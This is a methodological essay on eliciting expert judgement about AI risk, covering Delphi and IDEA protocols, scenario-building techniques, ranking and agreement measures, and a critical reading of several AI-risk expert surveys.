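Experts can log in to a website at any time until the organisers close the study. After answering a question, an expert immediately sees the current median, the interquartile range and other people's reasons. She can change her answer then or come back next week, when the figures may have changed. If her answer is far from the rest, the software may flag it and prompt her to explain. Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues compared this format with the round-based one and found similar results.

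Without rounds, experts revise their estimates in response to different information. The first expert to log in sees almost nothing, while the fortieth sees a median based on 39 answers. If the early experts are optimists, later ones see an optimistic median, and their revisions may help keep it optimistic. Some newer platforms show the group's answers on the slider each expert uses to answer, so she may see them before forming a view. A careful organiser would hide the group's answers from each expert until she has submitted a first estimate, and would store every version with its date. Analysts could then compare her estimates from before and after she saw the others' answers.

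### Estimates with a range and no need to agree

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) changes Delphi in a different way. Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide to it in 2018, and researchers have used the protocol for environmental risks and in political science.

Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them openly, in a meeting or online. A facilitator checks whether they have interpreted the question differently and asks for evidence on both sides, but does not ask them to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates.

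To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, and then her confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about how the answer could be surprisingly low or high before they settle on a best estimate.

The confidence figure makes ranges comparable. Suppose two experts estimate how many criminal groups will attempt a certain type of cyberattack next year. Ana says 10 to 60, with a best estimate of 20 and 70% confidence. Ben says 15 to 35, with a best estimate of 25 and 50% confidence. Ben's range looks much more precise, but he puts the chance that the truth lies outside it at one in two. To convert both ranges to 90% confidence, the researchers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90 and divide by the stated confidence:

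- Ana's range becomes about 7 to 71.
- Ben's range becomes 7 to 43.

Averaging the two gives a best estimate of 22.5 and a range of about 7 to 57. The conversion assumes that uncertainty grows linearly with the confidence level. This approximation is convenient, but it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of groups, which researchers then have to cut off.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues adopted the protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) to estimate how much AI adds to risks such as cybercrime. They divided the total damage into four factors instead of asking experts for it directly. The factors are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They divided the chance of success further by the tactics that an attack requires.

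In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 15%, the expected damage would rise to $60 million. With the total broken down this way, two experts who disagree about it can find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about how useful AI is to those criminals.

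Murray and colleagues start with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score on a relevant test, giving a most likely value and a confidence interval. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from distributions fitted to these answers and combines them to estimate how likely different losses are. Because the draws come from different experts' estimates, the experts don't have to agree on one number first.

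The method suits harms whose steps people can list. The researchers tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. They intend it to cover loss of control over AI too, but do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. They concede that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. Splitting a question into parts can also make an answer look sounder than it is, because an expert who has forgotten a route to disaster will not estimate any of its steps.

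### What Delphi studies of AI have covered

There is less Delphi evidence about transformative AI than the method's popularity might suggest. According to Sarma and colleagues, *The future of artificial intelligence: Insights from recent Delphi studies* (Alon and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 studies from 2014 to 2024 on health care, manufacturing and the general development of AI capability. Only the last of these subjects comes close to transformative AI.

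Ojanen and colleagues cite the same review when they note that very few Delphi studies, if any, had examined how to govern AI. They say most existing studies cover particular sectors, such as AI in pathology in 2030, AI in car factories and academic integrity in universities. The Delphi by Stahl and colleagues was broader, but it dealt with ethical problems and remedies in general terms.

Panels like these may be excellent judges of their own subjects, but a pathologist who expects AI to read most tissue samples by 2030 has not predicted whether AI will transform the economy or escape human control. The 13 studies therefore can't be counted as 13 pieces of evidence about those larger outcomes, and readers have to rely mainly on a handful of newer studies, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues.

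### Sackman's critique and the replies

The most thorough criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) judged the method by the standards psychologists apply to their own tests and found that most studies fell far short. Researchers wrote vague questions, chose "experts" without showing that they had relevant skill, and rarely checked whether a second panel would give the same answers. Sackman also thought that anonymity made people careless, because nobody had to answer for a bad forecast. Above all, he argued that the feedback pushed panellists towards the middle and that researchers then presented this agreement as a finding. He recommended that organisations stop using Delphi until experiments showed that it worked.

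Two replies appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but accused Sackman of blaming the method for the way people had used it. That is a fair answer to the complaints about vague questions and badly chosen panels, because careful researchers can fix both. It's a weaker answer to the complaint about pressure, since every Delphi study shows participants what the group thinks. Better feedback might reduce the pressure, but testing that would require the experiments Sackman wanted.

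Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort for very complex problems for which nobody has an adequate model. He thought it was useful for alerting people to issues they had missed, rather than for producing reliable agreement. By that standard, the 2020 research agenda succeeded, because it produced a list of questions worth asking. But a researcher who reports a panel's final median as the probability of an AI catastrophe is claiming more than Coates defended, and needs separate evidence that such medians are accurate.

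## Listing the drivers and building scenarios from them

Scenarios can describe how a catastrophe might come about, which even a reliable probability estimate does not include. But researchers who build scenarios from drivers discard far more possibilities than they keep, so they can drop one before any expert has rated it.

### From a long list to a short one

Most lists start with a search of published work, which misses ideas nobody has written down. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited AI safety researchers to describe risks missing from the questionnaire, and most of the scenarios the researchers described had no public write-up. Open questions and interviews can capture such ideas. Interviewers can also ask how a driver would work, though interviews reach fewer people.

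Researchers then merge near-duplicates, which can hide an unusual idea just as it can in a Delphi study. For example, an interviewee might expect millions of people to believe that AI systems are conscious and to resist switching any of them off. An analyst could reasonably file this under "public opinion", a driver with the states "supportive of AI" and "hostile to AI". The idea fits neither state well, because these people like AI and so make it harder to control. No scenario built from the list will then include the idea, even though nobody rejected it.

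The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an unusually detailed account of how it shortened such a list. Its staff used desk research and internal discussion to find 25 parameters, its word for drivers, that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. They kept nine that seemed as causally independent of one another as possible. They dropped "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly through their effect on others, and "downstream" ones, which mainly result from others. Job losses, for example, counted as downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

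Two of the upstream parameters were unusual. One was at least half of Americans perceiving AI as conscious, which staff thought would mostly affect the chance and details of an international agreement. The other was a developer going from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in less than a month. Staff thought this would mostly make misalignment more likely, with AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Both judgements are defensible, but leaving out these drivers also leaves out how they would lead to those outcomes. A scenario can include misaligned AI without a jump too fast for anyone to respond to, and the lack of time to respond is what worries people who fear such a jump. The Centre's tables also list only 22 of the 25 parameters, so outsiders can't check why the other three were dropped.

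### Combining states into futures

Morphological analysis is a common way of turning a short list of drivers into scenarios. Researchers choose the drivers, which they call dimensions, and list a few possible states for each. They then check every pair of states from different dimensions and remove any combination containing a pair that cannot occur together. They select a few of the remaining combinations to write up.

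Here is a small example with three dimensions of three states each:

| Speed of progress | Who controls the leading systems | Relations between major powers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | One developer | Agreement |
| Steady | A few companies | Competition |
| Sudden | Many groups | Arms race |

Taking one state from each column gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible futures. An expert then marks "sudden" and "many groups" as inconsistent, because whoever made the breakthrough would be too far ahead for others to catch up. That pair appears in three futures, one for each state in the third column, so ruling it out leaves 24.

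She may be wrong, because many groups could have the breakthrough within weeks if the developer publishes it or someone steals it. One of the three deleted futures, in which many groups suddenly gain powerful AI during an arms race, is among the most dangerous of the 27. Because it was deleted, later panellists will not estimate how likely it is.

Excluding a pair of states removes the same share of combinations however many dimensions are added. Six dimensions with three states each give 729 combinations, and excluding one pair removes 81 of them, or a ninth. Researchers can limit this loss by deleting only pairs that contradict each other by definition and keeping those that merely seem unlikely, so that experts can give them a low probability. They can also require several experts to agree on each deletion and publish the reasons.

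### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre gave each of its nine parameters two states, yes or no, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Staff then discarded pairs and triplets of states that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They describe four of these exclusions:

- **An arms race between the United States and China without AI that can speed up AI research at least threefold.** Staff doubted that governments would treat AI as a top security priority without it.
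- **A clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead over China, in the absence of an international agreement.** Staff assumed that these could not both be true.
- **Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without large-scale misuse.** Staff found this plausible but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers.
- **No automated AI research and no reliable way to align very capable systems.** Staff thought that alignment would matter less in such a world.

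Applied literally, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Only the front-runner rule is meant to exclude a contradiction, but the combination it excludes is possible under the Centre's own definitions. If a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead of every rival, there would be a clear front-runner and no American lead, which counts as an American lead of under a year. The arms race rule is a forecast about governments, which might start racing before anyone has automated research because they expect it to happen.

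Staff grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives and revised them with 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. They excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The Centre says it used elements of the Delphi method, but its experts commented on drafts and joined discussions rather than rating anything in repeated rounds. Their comments widened the range of futures. Staff had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after the feedback they added an ending in which the rival powers stay polarised for years without fighting.

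*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents the resulting scenarios as five stories with alternative endings. In "The Plateau", shortages of data and money stall progress, while smaller and cheaper models spread. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. A major incident slows development in "Diplomacy", the United States and China compete in "Arms Race", and self-improving AI brings very rapid progress in "Take-off". The endings of a story can differ greatly in how harmful they are. "The Plateau", for example, ends either with cheap, useful AI for most people or with a wave of cyberattacks after a research group strips the safeguards from an open-weight model.

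The Centre acknowledges that judgements of plausibility depend on who makes them, that its group may have under-represented some perspectives, and that some key experts could not take part fully. It stopped adding content in April 2025 and concedes that even one or two months can change the projected paths substantially. It gave no likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Readers therefore have no grounds for treating the five scenarios as equally likely or assuming that one of them must happen.

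### How one driver changes the odds of another

Morphological analysis treats a pair of states as either possible or impossible. In cross-impact analysis, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1960s, experts judge how much one event would change the probability of another.

Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of a major AI accident by 2035 and a 10% chance of a binding international agreement. She also thinks an accident would raise the chance of an agreement to 30%. Her probability of both is then 20% × 30% = 6%, three times the 2% she would get by treating the two events as independent.

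Her answers also determine the chance of an agreement if there is no accident. Of her 10% for an agreement, 6 points come from futures with an accident, so the other 4 must come from the 80% of futures without an accident. That makes the chance 4 ÷ 80 = 5%. If she says 10% when asked for this chance directly, her answers are inconsistent, and the facilitator can ask which one she wants to change.

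This procedure keeps unlikely combinations but gives them a low probability. It takes a lot of work, since nine drivers form 36 pairs and each pair needs a careful judgement. Looking at pairs also misses effects that depend on three drivers at once. For example, an accident might lead to an agreement only if the major powers are not already in an arms race. Many projects do not go this far. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* describes conventional scenario building as resource-intensive and its results as rarely stress-tested.

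A table of combined states also leaves out the order of events. *A holistic framework for forecasting transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposed judgmental distillation mapping, which combines many kinds of forecast into a map of future technologies with probabilities and dates. Gruetzemacher's dissertation describes these maps as directed graphs, with arrows connecting technologies. One arrow might run from AI agents that work reliably for weeks to automated AI research, and another from there to AGI. A separate route to AGI might run through a new kind of algorithm. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would then have to say which route will lead to it by then.

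*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* compares techniques, giving a range of 6 to 30 scenarios for this method and recommending it for complex cases that require probabilities. It also warns that the method takes a lot of resources and needs a diverse set of experts. Because the map consists of technologies, it is better suited to exploring what could lead to transformative AI than how governments would respond.

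### Which scenarios experts find plausible

Researchers can ask experts to judge the parts of a scenario or the finished story. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked about the parts. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with 47 possible conditions, and calculated that these could combine in 15,116,544 ways. (Their results list only 46 conditions, and the total fits that number.)

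The researchers recruited a wide range of people, including AI company safety teams, academic researchers, defence analysts and members of online forums. Respondents reported their own level of expertise. They submitted 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 sets of impact ratings, which many found harder to give. The table shows average ratings for some of the conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

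| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (a sudden leap in AI capability) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI systems that seek influence | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| International cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Respondents saw an arms race and influence-seeking AI as both likely and serious, but they doubted that a fast takeoff, the condition with the greatest impact, would happen. Respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings than the rest.

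The likelihood ratings are not probabilities. The three arrival periods exclude one another, so their probabilities could not add up to more than 1, but their ratings add up to 1.51. This undermines the next step, in which Kilian and colleagues scored pairs of conditions by averaging their likelihood ratings. They rated AGI 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. But two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all. If these ratings were probabilities, the probability of both would be at most 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent.

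An algorithm then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, which the researchers developed into scenarios. The mildest, "Balancing Act", has slow progress and weak systems. The most severe, "Emergence", combines a fast takeoff, an arms race and arrival within 20 years, and it came out as the least likely of the four. Grouping by score can put two conditions in the same scenario because experts found them similarly alarming, even if neither makes the other more likely. This procedure would probably miss a fast takeoff during a period of international cooperation, because the two have almost opposite impact ratings. The study is therefore better evidence about which developments worried its respondents than about which combinations of them they found plausible.

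Clarke and colleagues gave their experts finished scenarios. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, mostly at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, which could mean extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of these had been the cause:

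- A single hostile AI system rapidly becomes able to take over the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, take it from humans permanently.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans gradually lose influence.
- AI developments make a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
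- Some other scenario.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Because respondents had to assume a catastrophe, these figures do not measure how likely one is.

Most individual researchers gave the five scenarios quite different probabilities, although the medians were similar. About 64% gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher. The middle half of the answers for takeover by a single AI ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents had little confidence in their figures, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

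The scenarios also overlapped, and the definition of catastrophe was very broad. One reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the definition seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented. The organisers replied that they had intended this but should have said so clearly. Both studies collected their answers before the end of 2022, so they are weak evidence of what experts find plausible today.

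### What a vivid story does to people's estimates

The Centre's stories include invented companies, stock market crashes and conversations at dinner parties. Such details make a future easier to imagine, but adding one cannot make the story more probable. If a scenario depends on nine unrelated developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all nine happen is about 4%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one, because the detail shows them how the outcome could come about. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone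 and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, even though the second scenario had to be less likely because it required an additional event.

Scenarios can also make people less sure of themselves. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported in 1993 that students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. The two findings are compatible because a single vivid story can make its outcome seem more likely, while a set of contrasting scenarios can remind people of outcomes they had ignored. Neither experiment was about AI, and Schoemaker's participants were not experts.

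The survey by Clarke and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that a famous scenario can lose its influence on AI specialists. Takeover by a single AI, which many readers associate with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had received far more attention than the other scenarios, but its median estimate was not meaningfully higher. About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. But the probabilities of all the scenarios must add up to 100%, so a researcher who learned of new ones might have lowered her estimate for the old one without finding it any less plausible.

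Researchers could test this directly by asking AI experts for the probability of several outcomes, randomly assigning them to read one scenario, a contrasting set or none, and then asking again. In the meantime, organisers who want to use scenarios can at least collect estimates before showing experts any, and then show them more than one.

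## Ranking drivers and risks

The Centre for Future Generations cut its list from 25 drivers to nine through staff discussion. Other researchers ask a panel to rank the drivers. The same opinions can put different drivers first depending on the ranking method, since each method gives weight to something different, so a panel's ranking is less objective than it may look.

### Four ways to rank

Suppose five experts score four drivers from 0 to 10 for their influence on how AI turns out. The table's last three columns give each driver's mean score, the sum of its ranks (an expert's highest-scored driver gets rank 1) and the number of experts who put it first.

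| Driver | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean | Rank sum | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 14 | 2 |
| Computing power | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 9 | 1 |
| Theft of AI models | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 12 | 1 |
| Public opinion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.4 | 15 | 1 |

Theft of AI models has the highest mean rating, although four of the five experts gave it only 4 and the fifth gave it 10. Mean ratings reflect how strongly each expert feels, so one alarmed expert can move an item far up the list. They also give more influence to experts who use the whole scale than to those who score everything between 4 and 6.

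If the experts rank the drivers instead, computing power comes first with the lowest rank sum, because four experts placed it second and one placed it first. Ranking favors drivers with broad support and ignores the distances between scores. Expert 3's score of 10 for theft has the same effect as a 4 would, since either score puts theft at the top of her list.

Researchers can also ask each expert to name a few main concerns, usually three. If each expert names just one of the four drivers in the table, regulation wins with two votes, even though the other three experts gave it the table's lowest score. Naming top concerns is quick and works well with long lists, but it records only each expert's priorities, so a driver that every expert ranks fourth gets no votes when each names three.

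The fourth method, common in scenario work, plots impact against uncertainty. Each expert scores how much a driver would change the outcome and how unsure she is about which state it will take. Drivers that score high on both should differ between scenarios, while those with high impact and low uncertainty belong in every scenario as background. The plot is a sensible way to choose scenarios but a poor way to decide what to guard against, because a driver can be background however much harm it might do. Growth in computing power, for example, becomes background if experts are sure it will continue.

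Uncertainty on such a plot can mean each expert's own doubt or the disagreement between experts. If half a panel is sure there will be an arms race and the other half is sure there won't, the panel's average probability is 50% even though no expert is in doubt. A careful study would report both kinds of uncertainty.

### Measuring agreement on an order

A combined ranking does not show how far the experts agreed on it. The usual measure for this is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For *m* experts who each rank *n* items,

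W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The researchers find S by adding up the ranks each item received, subtracting the mean rank sum from each item's sum, and adding up the squared differences. If everyone gives the same ranking, the rank sums are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the rank sums are all equal, S and W are both 0.

In this example, four experts rank drivers A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
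|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank sum, all four | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Rank sum without expert 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The mean rank sum for all four experts is 10, so S is 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. W is (12 × 14) / (16 × 60) = 0.175, which is very low. Without the fourth expert, the mean rank sum is 7.5, S is 35, and W is (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.778.

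The combined order is A, B, C, D with or without the fourth expert, so readers of a report that gave only the order would not learn that one panellist considered D the most important driver and A the least. If he dropped out between rounds, W would more than quadruple without anyone changing their mind.

A low W can mean that the panel has two firmly opposed camps or that its members have no settled opinions. If two experts rank four drivers 1-2-3-4 and two rank them 4-3-2-1, every rank sum is 10 and W is 0. Random rankings would also tend to give a W close to 0 in a large panel. Only the individual rankings can distinguish the two cases.

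### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used two of the four methods, mean ratings and a top three, in a Delphi study published in June 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the study with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank reviewed the design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the analysis.

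The team recruited experts by inviting people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form and approaching people through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Since 214 experts finished all three rounds, at least 51 of them must have come through the form or the networks, for which there is no response rate.

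Of the panellists who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Among those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe. The researchers acknowledge that self-nomination may have made the panel unusually worried.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but a different group rated each risk. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic than specialists in toxic content, weapons will rank higher partly for that reason. One way to check for this effect would be to compare only risks that the same people rated.

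For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and calculated a mean severity. Two invented experts show what this mean leaves out:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 5 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 3.30 |
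| Expert Y | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 3.30 |

The chance of catastrophe is 15% for X and zero for Y, but their means are equal. The numbering also spaces the severity levels equally, although level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million and level 5 more than a million. Moving ten percentage points of probability from severe to catastrophic raises the mean by only 0.1. Mean severity therefore favours risks that experts expect to do steady, substantial harm over those with a small chance of enormous harm. The study collected full probability distributions, so readers can examine the probability of catastrophe separately.

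Panellists gave their first ratings in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, they received the charts and anonymous comments along with a language model's summaries of the comments. The survey form already contained each panellist's earlier answers, which saved time in a very long questionnaire. However, panellists who left an answer untouched resubmitted it, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that they had reconsidered it.

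### The most severe risks

Experts answered the severity question twice, once for each of two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments continue their present practices without adding AI-specific safeguards. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The catastrophic percentages are averages of the experts' estimates.

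| Risk | Experts in this risk | Mean severity | Catastrophic, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
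| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or copying itself, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or goals its developers did not intend. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both.

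Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average catastrophic probability of at least 10%. These figures should not be combined into one probability of disaster, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask for, because the risks are far from independent. If 18 risks were independent and had a 10% probability each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But a single catastrophe could count under several risks. For example, if a company in a race skips its safety tests, regulators miss this, and criminals use the resulting model to shut down a continent's power grids, that could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If every catastrophe overlapped in this way, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest average for any single risk.

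This overlap also affects the ranking. Competitive dynamics and governance failure cause harm through other risks on the list, and panellists disagreed about how to score such drivers. One raised her ratings for competitive dynamics because she could trace severe harms to companies cutting corners on safety. Another gave lack of transparency a very low chance of harm because he thought other risks on the list already covered its consequences. If specialists in one driver tend to reason like her and those in another like him, the two drivers will get different ranks even if everyone agrees about what will happen.

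### What counted as a catastrophe

The full scale covers ten types of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy. More than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses are two of its thresholds for catastrophe. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, when several types of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

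The financial threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it when six experts who tested the questionnaire pointed out that this was too low, since some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale. "Severe" still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to no level.

Even $100 billion may not be a very high threshold if it is a five-year total. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted fraud already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing $100 billion by five. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. A third asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have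 happened without it.

The 18 risks above 10% are therefore best read as those the panel thought could plausibly cause very large losses of some kind by 2030. The figures do not separate the probability of mass death from that of other losses. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing guidelines for American dams. The comparison with dams is much stronger if the catastrophe is a million deaths than if it is $100 billion of accumulated fraud.

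The researchers concede that different types of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. Irreversible authoritarian rule and a million deaths both score 5, though some people would consider the first much worse. The scale also did not cover harm to AI systems, which made AI welfare, one of the 24 risks, difficult to rate. The researchers therefore left it out of the main figures and warn against treating its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

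### What mitigations would change

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. It did not fall below 5% for any of the 24.

The largest falls were in risks that started high, such as dangerous capabilities, which fell by about ten percentage points. Experts may think these risks respond better to safeguards, or the figures may have had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations, but three risks with similar starting points allow a partial check. Competitive dynamics and AI misalignment both started at about 17%, and so did environmental harm, according to the trade publication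 PPC Land. With mitigations, competitive dynamics fell to 7%, misalignment to 9% and environmental harm to 12%. Room to fall cannot explain these differences, though the three groups of raters may have had different policies in mind.

The researchers kept the description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget or policy, so one expert may have imagined a law requiring safety tests and another a voluntary code. The same people also answered both versions of the question, and anyone asked about a world with more safeguards will naturally give a lower number. One panellist noticed shifts of about five points and wondered how many people were simply subtracting a round figure. The results show that experts expect mitigations to help, but are weak evidence of how much any actual policy would achieve.

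### How the method changes the ranking

The top five risks have nearly the same mean severity, but the ranking changes when risks are sorted by the chance of catastrophe. False information drops from fifth place to eighth or lower, behind environmental harm, misalignment and governance failure, which all rank outside the top five by mean severity. Its high mean must come largely from harms below the catastrophic level. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, lets readers sort the risks by either measure.

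The charts include a plot of severity against likelihood. It looks like the impact and uncertainty plot, but neither of its axes measures how unsure the experts were. The study derived both severity and likelihood from the same 100 points, so a risk that scores high on one will usually score high on the other.

For the top-three question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. Saeri and colleagues decided against a full ranking because ordering 24 items is tiring and produces unreliable results near the bottom. The most common choices were:

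- Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts)
- Power centralisation (23.5%)
- Disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- Loss of consensus reality, meaning a shared sense of what is true (21.6%)
- Dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Only a little over a quarter of the panel picked the leading risk, though that is about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. Competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five by mean severity, did not make this list.

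Overreliance and unsafe use of AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked eighth among top concerns but only 20th by severity. The two rankings used different questions and different voters, since only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity. One panellist chose it as a top concern because people lose the habit of judging for themselves so slowly that nobody notices, and the loss is hard to reverse. None of the ten types of harm directly describes this loss, so someone can give overreliance a low severity rating and still consider it a top concern.

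Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. A government preparing for a disaster before 2030 should look first at the chance of catastrophe, while an organisation looking for dangers that standard measures of harm overlook would learn more from the top concerns.

Kendall's W cannot measure how well this panel agreed because its basic formula requires every expert to rank every item. These experts chose three favourites or rated only the risks they knew.

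### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible for addressing it. It rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Providers of computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. The panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 sectors, it rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed.

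For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% matching it exactly, though the supplement gives the
second threshold as 50%. Of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about extreme cases. That may be true, but the second condition is also easier to meet at the end of the scale, because a median of 5 requires about half the panel or more to answer 5, while the median can be 3 even if very few people answer 3.

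Panellists disagreed about responsibility partly because they used the word differently. One rated governance bodies as only minimally responsible for AI-assisted fraud. He argued that judges are not responsible for the crimes that come before them, a view that better data on fraud would not change.

### Disagreement about the worst outcomes

The researchers did not apply a consensus rule to severity because each expert had given a full distribution. Most experts expected harm at around the "substantial" level. They disagreed sharply about catastrophe, especially for risks with little historical precedent, including dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, two of the top five.

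The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. It would shrink if more people with equally varied opinions took part. With up to 120 raters, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points among individual answers. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, a spread that large around an average of 21.5% means that some experts gave very high figures while many gave low ones. For example, the average would have been the same if a fifth of them had said 80% and the rest about 7%.

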